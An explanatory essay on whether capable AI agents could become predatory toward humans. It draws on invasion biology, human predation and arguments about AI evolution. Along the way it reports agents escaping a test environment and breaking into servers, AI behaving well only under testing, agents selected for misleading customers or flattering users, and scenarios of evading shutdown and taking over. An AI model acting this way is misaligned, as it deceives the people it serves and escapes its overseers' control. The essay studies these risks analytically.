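# Could powerful AI systems become predatory or adversarial toward humans? The arguments and the replies

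## What does it mean to call an AI system predatory or adversarial?

Researchers, philosophers and technology executives have argued for years about whether highly capable AI systems could come to exploit people or work against them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, warns that AI systems "could become like an invasive species" and out-compete humans. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) compares living alongside machines smarter than any person to "sleeping next to a tiger". Others reply that such machines have no appetites because they are products that people designed and trained.

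The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. News reports now often describe agents as "going rogue", which Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains as acting beyond the task they were set. This definition is broad enough to apply whether or not the system was aiming at harm.

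Predatory behaviour means gaining by taking from others what they would not knowingly give, with or without malice. A pickpocket does this, and so does a lender who hides the real interest rate in the small print. Adversarial behaviour means choosing actions because they defeat another party's aims or defences, as a chess player does without wishing the opponent ill. Hostile intent is narrower and means that harming people is one of the system's aims, rather than a side effect or a means to something else. Much of the disagreement arises because people take "predatory" to imply hostile intent, although predators in nature, such as pike, kill without ill will.

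### How developers make models and agents

A modern AI model learns its behaviour in training rather than having it programmed line by line. The model is a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts them to make that mistake less likely. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next piece of text. Since the text comes from across the internet, the model learns patterns in how people explain and cooperate, and also in how they bluff, threaten and cheat.

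Post-training then makes this base model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct.

In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it, and training finds a way. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes two ways in which the result can differ from what the designer wanted. In reward misspecification, the reward itself favours the wrong thing. For example, a system that earned points in a boat-racing game steered in circles collecting points and never won the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is sound, but what the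 system learns carries over badly to new situations. One system that had learned to pick up shields against monsters kept collecting them where there were no monsters. In both cases the system did something no one asked for, without anything like ill will.

A model alone only produces output. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that supplies memory and tools and runs the model in a loop. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used agents and required four properties of each:

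- autonomy: the agent does most of a task without continuous input from the user;
- goal complexity: it can break an objective as broad as "make money" into steps, which in practice meant at least three tool calls of its own;
- environmental interaction: it can change things on a computer as well as talk about them;
- generality: it copes with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

They caution that they use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying that the systems have human-like intention or consciousness. The word "predatory" needs the same caution.

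### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AI systems may prey on people can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

On the *hostile* reading, the system wants to harm people, like a vindictive rival who will accept a loss to see you fail. The AI researcher David Krueger's newspaper column *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* mentions an apparent example, a post proposing a "total purge" of humanity on Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. The post is weak evidence about what any system aims at, because human users give those agents instructions and some people have impersonated agents on the site. In a more serious version of the hostile reading, the malice starts with a person. As Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, if a recipe for a rogue AI became generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people would be enough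 to build one.

On the *instrumental* reading, the system harms people without malice, as a means to some other goal, much as a fraudster wants your savings and has no interest in your misery. Stephen Hawking told an online audience that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", in an answer reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He gave the example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in a 2016 challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan that an AI need not hate you to hurt you. Caplan, a sceptic, granted that AI systems are not "automatically nice". The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which is built to make as many paper clips as possible and converts everything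 into paper clips, including people. The example rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.

On the *selection* reading, exploitative behaviour spreads because it succeeds, though nothing in the system aims at it. A virus has no plans, but the strains that spread well are the ones that survive. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a sales agent and keeps whichever sells most. If the best seller misleads elderly customers, the company will copy that version, perhaps without learning why it did so well. Hendrycks develops this view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he contrasts the older picture of a single "fanatical optimizer" that destroys humanity with his own, in which evolutionary forces "erode" us. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that people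 might gradually be displaced without anyone deciding that they should be.

These readings lead to different expectations. A hostile system would do harm even where it gained nothing. An instrumental one should stop when exploitation no longer serves its goal or when an easier way to reach that goal appears. Under selection, a system examined on its own might look harmless, and the problem would be visible only by looking at which versions people or circumstances had kept over time. The remedies differ as well, because removing a bad aim from a system would not change a market that rewards the next exploitative version.

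### Two senses of "evolutionarily unprecedented"

Writers on both sides describe AI agents as something new in evolution, and they mean two things by it. The first is that natural selection did not produce these agents. A cat stalks because its ancestors ate by stalking, but a language model has no such ancestors. The second is that human instincts and institutions (lasting sets of rules and roles, such as markets, courts and tax codes) have never had to deal with anything like them. Smith makes the second point when he writes that, for the first time in recorded history, humans are ceasing to be the most intelligent beings on the planet.

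The two senses support opposite sides of the debate. The lack of an evolutionary past supports the critics, because animals got hunger, fear and the urge to dominate through selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accordingly reject the argument that natural selection will give AI systems instinctive drives for self-preservation and dominance. They note that a process can be more or less Darwinian and find the argument unconvincing as it stands. But defences tend to come from experience, so the lack of earlier encounters supports those who worry.

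Something can be new to those it encounters without lacking an evolutionary past. A snake that reaches an island of flightless birds is new to the birds, but it has a long evolutionary past. Today's AI agents are new to humans and also lack an evolutionary past, so the two properties are easy to confuse. AI systems might eventually acquire an evolutionary past if they copied themselves and competed for long enough.

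### What release at scale involves

AI can become widespread in several ways, which leave people with different amounts of control. Most people use AI as a service, through a website or an app. Bengio and colleagues put the users of leading systems at 700 million or more a week in early 2026. The company providing the service keeps the model's weights on machines it controls, so it can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it.

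By contrast, anyone can download published weights and run the model elsewhere, outside any monitoring. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that no one can recall the weights after release. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that some malicious users of Anthropic's Claude moved to open models after running into its safeguards.

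Agents that act on the open internet may run on either kind of model, and their actions affect third parties who never agreed to use them. Most of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not by default tell users or third parties that they are AI. Nearly all of the 30 depend on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a weakness in one family could affect many products at once.

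### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for expecting predatory AI runs as follows.

1. The agents are highly capable.
2. People and institutions have no defences fitted to them.
3. Something pushes the agents toward exploitation.
4. Large numbers make the harm hard to reverse.

If all four premises hold, releasing such agents widely risks exploitation on a scale that people would struggle to undo. The third premise does not specify what does the pushing, so each of the three readings can fill it in. The argument also assumes that somebody releases the agents. Bales and colleagues give three reasons this could happen even though a catastrophe is bad for business: competition rewards speed, some people will not take the danger seriously, and a system may appear safe during development and become dangerous after deployment. They advise reading arguments of this kind as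 attempts to show plausibility rather than proof. That seems right here too, because most objections make a premise less likely without refuting it.

Doubts about capability are the oldest objection. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* collects several from a time when AI worked only at specific tasks such as driving or winning at "Jeopardy!". In one, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared fear of superintelligence to seeing better combustion engines and expecting warp drives. General-purpose models can now do a wider range of tasks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes more recent forecasts that run from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment. This criticism applies more to predictions of extinction than to the first premise, which requires much less capability, since agents need only be skilled enough to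 exploit someone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed roughly that level of skill when they got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

Against the second premise, security specialists say that defenders have seen most of this before. Sabin finds general agreement that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more capable, but that the tactics remain familiar. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, likewise says that defences improve along with attacks, but adds that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. The objection is strongest in computer security, which has a profession devoted to defence. Few tax codes, for example, have a security team, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, expects AI systems to find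 and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems too.

The third premise is the most disputed on philosophical grounds. Critics say that AI systems have no drives, and that talk of rogue agents projects human motives onto software. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that training had rewarded them for communicating with one another. This counts against the hostile reading but much less against the instrumental one, because rewarding a system for results can itself push it toward adversarial behavior. People can also push it that way. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* says that AI may have no intrinsic desire to dominate, but that humans certainly do and could bring it to any partnership with machines.

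The objection to the fourth premise is about hardware. An ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked devices, costs little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, described that cost to Sabin as "a clear leash". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that today's most capable models need massive data centres, and that few places could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that an agent could rent or hijack computing power outside its developer's control, so that no one could unplug it. The hardware objection looks strong for now against the largest models, but it may weaken because developers can now pass on much of a large model's skill by cheaply training small models on its outputs.

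Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made a well-known objection that doesn't address any of the four premises. In the 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she called the hand-wringing over superintelligence a distraction from discrimination that software was already causing at work, at home and in the courts. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing, she used the predator image mockingly, writing that the loudest voices in the debate belong to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat may be "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already face marginalisation or bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". An Undark article accepts that distraction is a legitimate concern but reports no evidence that it has happened, and suggests that the publicity more likely brought present-day problems more attention and money.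 Crawford's examples do little to discredit the instrumental and selection readings, because a biased sentencing or hiring program harms people without any ill will.

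## What does the history of species say about meeting a more capable one?

The idea of AI as an apex predator, which Crawford mocked, belongs to an older and more serious line of argument. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that machines able to learn from experience would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers", and that people should then expect the machines to take control. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, as saying that people would survive only if the machines allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who is less worried, recalls both predictions in Information Age.

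Today the argument is usually an analogy with other animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. Gorillas could not keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with humans, and he asks whether humans can keep theirs in a world with much more intelligent machines. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, sets out the steps roughly as follows.

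1. Humans control what happens to other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have greater cognitive abilities.
2. If something with greater cognitive abilities than humans appears, humans will therefore lose control over the future.
3. AI will have greater cognitive abilities than humans.

The first premise rests on the fact that when people and animals want the same land, people nearly always get it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that chimpanzees had good reason to switch humanity off but couldn't, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this even better. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has likewise written that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant.

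AI Impacts' version also concludes that the future would lose most of its value, which requires a further step in the argument. A gorilla in a well-run reserve may eat well and live long, but it has no say in whether a road goes through the forest. Losing control would leave people dependent on what the more capable party wants. If the argument is right, AI systems would have the means to prey on people, but it doesn't show that they would have a reason to.

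Few people think that AI already meets the third premise in the sense that matters here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that current systems could not make humanity lose control. To do that, AI would need to be far better at carrying out long plans on its own, hiding its actions from its supervisors, getting into systems that matter in the physical world and preventing its own shutdown. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that "we're not there yet", but says in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that AI is on a path to replacing humans as the smartest species.

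The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, thinks the second-species argument is the most succinct argument for AI risk. In his version, the premise is that advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic" but values it because it prompts an intuition.

Carlsmith also regrets how much the argument leaves out, which he illustrates with two documentaries. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wary octopus reaches out and touches his hand. In *Grizzly Man*, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and loves them so much that he will not put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith wants people to approach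 AI with Foster's gentleness, but without assuming, as Treadwell did, that the other side feels the same.

Foster could safely be gentle because he was by far the stronger of the two. Carlsmith is also troubled that AI systems, unlike either animal, will seem human, because developers train them to. Treadwell treated the bears as if they were people underneath. A user whose AI companion remembers her birthday and asks about her mother has far more reason than he had to think the affection is mutual, but she may be just as wrong.

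### The snake on Guam

Ecologists have studied in detail what a capable newcomer can do to animals that have never met anything like it. The standard example is the brown tree snake, which reached the Pacific island of Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in cargo. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* estimates that the population began with ten snakes or fewer, possibly a single pregnant female.

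The snake spread across Guam for two decades while hardly anyone noticed. By 1970, according to USDA APHIS's *NWRC Research Areas*, native birds had disappeared from all but the northern third of the island. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* recounts that the ecologist Julie Savidge worked with pathologists and pesticide specialists to search the forests for a disease, found no sign of one, and concluded that the snake was responsible. She published her evidence in 1987, some forty years after the snake arrived.

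By then most of the damage was done. *Biology and impacts of Pacific island invasive species* (2007) attributes the loss of 13 of Guam's 22 native breeding bird species to the snake. Of the 12 species that lived in the forest, 10 disappeared and the other two became scarce. The effects extend to the forests themselves, where Island Conservation (2025) reports that fewer new trees now take root. The snakes also climb power lines, and Discover Wildlife reports that they caused 44 power cuts on the island in 2025.

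Guam's birds were easy prey because they had no experience of a predator that climbs trees at night. Biologists call this prey naivety. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* defines it as a failure to recognise a predator and defend against it, owing to the lack of a shared evolutionary history. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* distinguishes four forms, and each has a recognisable counterpart among people dealing with AI:

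- The prey does not recognise the predator, as when someone takes a machine on the phone for a grandson in trouble.
- It recognises the predator but responds in a way that does not work, like a bank that meets the threat of cloned voices with a voice check.
- It responds well and loses anyway, because the predator is better at attack than the prey is at defence.
- It overreacts and pays for that, like a patient who stops answering unknown numbers and misses the hospital's call.

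The harm that introduced predators do is usually explained by both their prey's naivety and their own numbers, according to *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*. An introduced predator may have left behind the larger predators, competitors and parasites that limited its numbers at home, so it becomes very common and meets its prey more often. This matches the fourth premise of the case for predatory AI, in which large numbers make the harm hard to reverse.

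*When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* points out that surviving prey must learn and adapt, so no predator remains new forever. Experience of one predator can also help prey against a similar one. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that island bandicoots, small Australian marsupials, are naive to dogs, while their mainland relatives, which have long lived alongside dingoes, are not. This preparation can be quite narrow. Skinks on one group of Pacific islands react to the smell of the Pacific rat, which they have known for thousands of years, but not to the smell of the ship rat.

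Like the mainland bandicoots, people have long experience of a threat, in their case human swindlers. Security specialists say that AI-driven attacks still use familiar tactics. An agent that copies human fraud will therefore meet existing defences, though it may work too fast for them. Naivety would matter most if an agent found a method that no swindler had tried.

Guam is also an extreme case, and most introduced species do no comparable harm. Under the "tens rule", a rule of thumb in invasion biology, about one in ten species introduced into the wild establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. That is about one in a hundred overall, although later counts for vertebrates were many times higher. Reasoning from Guam alone means picking the worst outcome from a long list of introductions, most of them forgotten.

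### Could escaped AI establish itself?

AI agents that escaped their developers would have to establish themselves too. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who would not be very surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed. He doubts that they are good at what they do or would last long without human support. He expects many of them within a few years, but no catastrophe on the scale others predict, because he questions what coercive power they would have. The blog replies that they could seize the software behind banks, power grids and air traffic control.

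Guam's snake population grew from a tiny, unimpressive start, so a start like that is little evidence that an invader will stay rare. But the snakes found food wherever they went, and an escaped AI agent that could not get computing power would stay rare, however naive its victims were.

TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that explicitly compares AI to an invasive species. The comparison applies to future systems that would reproduce, adapt and compete. TechRadar contrasts these with current AI, which learns from fixed datasets. For today's agents, the snake example is therefore more useful for understanding why the prey was vulnerable than how the predator spread.

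### Humans as the newcomer

The second-species argument depends on what humans have done to other animals, which ecologists have tried to measure. In *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015) gathered 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills in a year. The estimates came from more than 300 studies, according to the University of Victoria. Humans killed adult prey at median rates up to 14 times those of other predators. Most other predators concentrate on the young. Adults matter because they breed.

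The gap varied greatly with the prey. Smithsonian magazine's *Modern Humans Have Become Superpredators* breaks the results down:

| Prey | Human killing of adults compared with that of other predators |
|---|---|
| Plant-eaters on land | About the same |
| Carnivores on land | About nine times as high |
| Marine fish | A median of 14% of adult biomass a year, against about 1% |

The article attributes the difference to technology, which freed people from the usual limits on predators. When hares become scarce, lynx starve and the hares recover, but people who fish out one species can live on farmed food or fish for another.

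Fisheries scientists objected strongly to the figure of 14. Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington, writing for Sustainable Fisheries UW, pointed out that it comes from comparing humans with each other predator species separately. Fifteen species in the data eat a fish called the round sardinella. Nine take 1% or less a year, while the top three take 71%, 44% and 40%, so the median of 1% doesn't reflect most of the killing. When Hilborn compared total deaths across 223 fish stocks, fishing killed about half as many adult fish as natural causes, mostly predators.

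Hilborn's correction is sound, but the narrower finding still holds, since humans do kill more than the typical rival species does. Anyone applying the figure to AI would need to make the same distinction. An AI system might defraud more people than any single criminal does and still defraud fewer than all human criminals combined.

The later *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) looks at the number of species affected. Humans hunt, fish or collect 14,663 of the 46,755 vertebrate species examined, or 31%. Compared with 19 other predators over the same territory, humans used about 5 to 300 times as many species. Only 55% of the exploited species are killed for food, and many of the rest end up as pets. Few of the people involved wish the animals any harm, and those who collect parrots may be very fond of them.

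The 2023 paper also describes how humans use their intelligence to get around defences that work against other predators. Many fish gather in schools, which protects them from ordinary predators but makes them easier to catch with a trawler's net. Human institutions have protective practices that can be exploited in the same way. A password-reset service helps customers who forget their passwords, but it also gives fraudsters a way into their accounts.

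Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large animals died out in the last tens of thousands of years of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. Researchers have long disagreed about whether human hunting was to blame. Some think it was, because in Australia and the Americas the losses came after people arrived, while Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people, lost fewer. Others blame the changing climate, and many think the two worked together. If hunters were even partly responsible, small bands with stone-tipped weapons helped wipe out whole species, probably without anyone intending it or living long enough to notice.

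Darimont and colleagues also note that habitat destruction, invasive species and climate change can threaten a species more than hunting does. A farmer who drains a marsh, for example, harms the frogs there without being hostile to them. This part of the record supports the instrumental reading of the AI argument, in which harm is a by-product of some other aim, but gives hardly any support to the hostile reading.

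People have also limited how much they take from other species. Hilborn's example is the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska, where people catch about two thirds of the returning adults and the stocks are at record levels after more than a century of management. So a more capable species can exploit another heavily without destroying it, if it understands the consequences and cares about them, though the salmon have no say in how many are caught.

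### How well the comparison fits AI

The most obvious difference is that gorillas did not design humans. People choose what to train an AI system on, test it before release and can decline to release it at all. Breeders used comparable control to turn wolves into dogs. Carlsmith grants that this weakens the comparison with aliens or a rival species. Defenders of the analogy answer that developers choose the reward but not everything that training produces, and they can point to the boat-racing system that went in circles to collect points. Soares thinks people can solve this engineering problem but fears they will not have the time. How much their control over AI helps depends on whether they use it before release.

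A related objection is that AI is much less foreign to people than a snake is to a bird, because language models learn from human writing. But people have always been in danger from other people, whose minds are fully human. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, expects a much smarter AI to be very good at manipulation "because it will have learned that from us". Familiarity with human life could make an AI system kinder or better at deceiving people, since its training text contains many examples of both kindness and deception.

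Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, attacked the idea of "more intelligent" in a 2017 essay, arguing that intelligence is many separate abilities that can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. AI Impacts lists the similar objections that calculators do not rule over anyone and that elephants are much cleverer than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense.

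These examples disprove the crude claim that the cleverer creature always wins. The defenders' best answer comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who bases the argument on the particular tasks by which people gain and keep control. These tasks include planning, persuading, writing software and making money, but not remembering acorns. An AI system that was better than people at these tasks could be dangerous even if it was worse than a toddler at folding a towel.

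Kelly also predicted that no single AI would do everything better than humans, just as no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. But his comparison also supports the opposing view, because machines as a class do outdo human muscle. Tractors, lorries and trams replaced horses on farms and in cities, though none of them could do everything a horse does. When many agents are at work, their combined abilities are what matter.

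Kelly makes a stronger point about what he called "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve hard problems. He noted that curing a disease takes experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. The same limit would slow an AI system that needed factories or laboratories, but it would slow one much less if it only had to send emails or look for security flaws in software, because each attempt takes seconds.

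AI Impacts suggests that humans dominate other species more through culture, by communicating and storing what they learn, than through individual brainpower. A person alone in a forest without tools or training is no great threat to a bear. If so, an AI that was merely brighter than any individual might not displace a whole civilisation. This explanation changes the first premise but doesn't make AI look much safer, because language models are trained on much of what that civilisation has written down, and agents can exchange what they find in moments.

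Hinton has also said that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Walsh replies that babies control their parents, and that American presidents govern without being smarter than every citizen. Both examples are real, but they depend on special conditions. Babies succeed because evolution made parents strongly attached to their young, and a neglected baby has no other way to control an adult. Presidents rely on laws and on officials who carry out their orders. To keep control of a more capable AI, people would need to build something that served the same purpose as parental attachment or law, and Walsh's examples show only that such things can exist. Walsh concedes that "in broad terms, Hinton has a point", since apes and ants now depend on human goodwill.

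All this limits what we can learn from other species. Only one species with human-like intelligence has taken over the planet, and no one can calculate a probability from one case. Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Examples from other species can still show that great harm does not require malice, that something that starts small may grow, and that the victims' lack of experience can matter as much as the attacker's skill. Finding out whether any of this applies to a particular AI system requires studying that system.

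The comparison can also mislead people about who is responsible. Nobody decided to bring the snake to Guam, whereas companies build AI agents on purpose and choose when to release them. A Fortune (2026) commentary raises a similar objection to expressions such as "going rogue" and "escape". It argues that they are convenient for AI companies because they present the agents as acting on their own and draw attention away from the people behind them.

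## Would competition and copying breed AI systems that exploit people?

Companies decide when to release an AI agent and which versions to keep, copy and build on. In the selection version of the case for predatory AI, thousands of these decisions could together produce systems that exploit people, even though nobody asked for such a system. The general idea is old. Boudry and Friederich recall that in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

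### Natural selection outside biology

Natural selection does not require genes, or even living things. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together enough to produce it:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differential fitness: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

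When all three hold, traits that lead to more copies become more common, whatever their other effects. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Browsers had different features, each version built on the last, and users moved to the browsers that worked better. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

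AI agents meet the conditions in much the same way. Companies adapt them to different jobs, so they vary. Rob Brooks points out in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new model adds to this variation, intentionally or not. Developers reuse the code, data and designs of systems that worked, so new agents resemble old ones. Customers adopt some agents more than others. Hendrycks adds that the copying need not be exact, because a rival that imitates a popular feature also passes it on. His critics accept all of these points.

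The speed of evolution depends on how quickly generations pass, and AI generations could be short. A human generation takes decades, but a company can compare two versions of an agent and replace the weaker one overnight.

### Selfish behaviour without malice

Hendrycks argues that this process will favour "selfish" AI systems. In his technical sense of the word, a selfish system behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. One of his examples is lions. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered. They do this without knowing about genes or bearing the cubs any malice. Lions that cared for every cub would have fewer of their own, so a gene for such kindness would not last long.

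AI systems could acquire similar habits from the way companies choose them. A firm might have two equally good bookkeeping agents, one that it can remove in an afternoon and another that handles payroll, invoices and tax returns in a way no employee fully understands. When the firm cuts costs, it will remove the first. The second survives because it is hard to switch off, even though it never tried to survive. Hendrycks similarly argues that people keep agents that seem useful, so an agent can spread by seeming more useful than it is, for example by telling its users what they already believe.

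Some of his other examples define "selfish" too broadly. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, but that definition would also cover a tractor. Predatory behaviour is narrower, because it means taking what people would not knowingly give. An agent that wins customers by being cheap and accurate may put clerks out of work without preying on anyone. Selection will produce predatory AI only where agents that exploit people are copied more than agents that serve them well.

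### Why choosing safe systems may not be enough

Hendrycks doubts that competition will let people choose AI systems that treat people well, even though people do the choosing. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the other can, and it can also break the law when that would be profitable and go unnoticed. The rival will tend to earn more, so the law-abiding company must copy it or lose business. A careful developer controls only its own agents, and its restraint may just let a competitor take its customers.

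Dependence makes this worse, because once an agent helps run a power grid or a bank, withdrawing it may cause more trouble than putting up with its faults. Hendrycks also thinks developers have been trading safety for performance for decades. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Modern neural networks can do far more, but no one can inspect how they work in the same way.

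Even a developer who wants only safe systems has to tell which ones are safe. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so regulators who meant to reward clean cars rewarded cars that passed the test. An AI agent that could recognise a test might likewise behave safely only while being tested. Hendrycks compares this with human societies, which have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. He quotes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who wrote that predatory humans "usually don't dare to express their predatory tendencies". They behave well when they might be caught, so they escape punishment and pass the same inclinations on to their children.

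Hendrycks concludes that it makes little difference whether people or circumstances do the selecting, because people under competitive pressure choose what competition rewards.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on catching the bad copies. In the example of the sales agent, 1% of the copies in use at the start mislead elderly customers and the rest are honest. The misleading copies sell more, so in each round companies copy them 5% more than the honest ones.

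The ratio of misleading to honest copies starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round, so after *n* rounds it is 1.05ⁿ ÷ 99. The two kinds become equally common after about 94 rounds, when 1.05ⁿ = 99.

The misleading version makes up less than a tenth of the total for roughly the first 49 rounds, so a casual observer might dismiss it, but it reaches half only 45 rounds later. If each round is a new release and there are four releases a year, 94 rounds take more than 23 years. If each round is a nightly comparison, after which a company shifts customers to the agents that sell more, they take about three months.

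If developers catch and withdraw a share *d* of the misleading copies in each round, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − *d*). This factor is below 1 when *d* exceeds about 4.8%.

| Misleading copies withdrawn each round | Change in the ratio each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5% | Half of all copies after about 94 rounds |
| 2% | +2.9% | Half after about 161 rounds |
| 4% | +0.8% | Half after about 577 rounds |
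| 6% | −1.3% | The ratio halves about every 53 rounds |
| 10% | −5.5% | The ratio halves about every 12 rounds |

This result supports the view that people can keep control, because catching one misleading copy in twenty each round would be enough to stop the misleading version from spreading. But the required share rises with the profit from misleading customers. If companies copied the misleading version 50% more, developers would have to withdraw a third of its copies every round. The calculation also assumes that a company acts on what it finds, even when the misleading agent is its best seller.

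Hendrycks and his critics disagree largely about whether people would detect exploitative systems. Hendrycks expects such systems to go unnoticed by the people selecting against them, while his critics expect developers, customers and regulators to notice and stop using them.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in what he calls Darwinian spaces, scoring them on several scales by how closely they resemble the clearest cases. One scale is how closely copies match the original, and another is how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck.

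On several of these scales, AI is far from wild animals. Animals change in small steps and inherit their traits from their parents, while engineers redesign AI systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from rival companies. The difference Boudry and Friederich consider most important is that intelligent people with some foresight decide which systems get copied.

They therefore compare AI development to domestication. Biologists usually consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs meet it, and breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from having puppies. Blind selection among wolves would hardly have favoured meekness. AI systems are also domesticated by this test. OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing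 with other models in the wild.

In their view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which covers the breeding of poodles as well as the evolution of wolves, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection. The objection is sound, and it removes most of the support for the idea that competition between companies is enough to give AI systems an animal's urge to survive and dominate.

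It does much less to rule out exploitation, which depends on what the breeder wants and who suffers from it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and could breed AI weapons to kill. The misleading sales agent is also fully domesticated. Its owner controls every copy and keeps it because it makes money.

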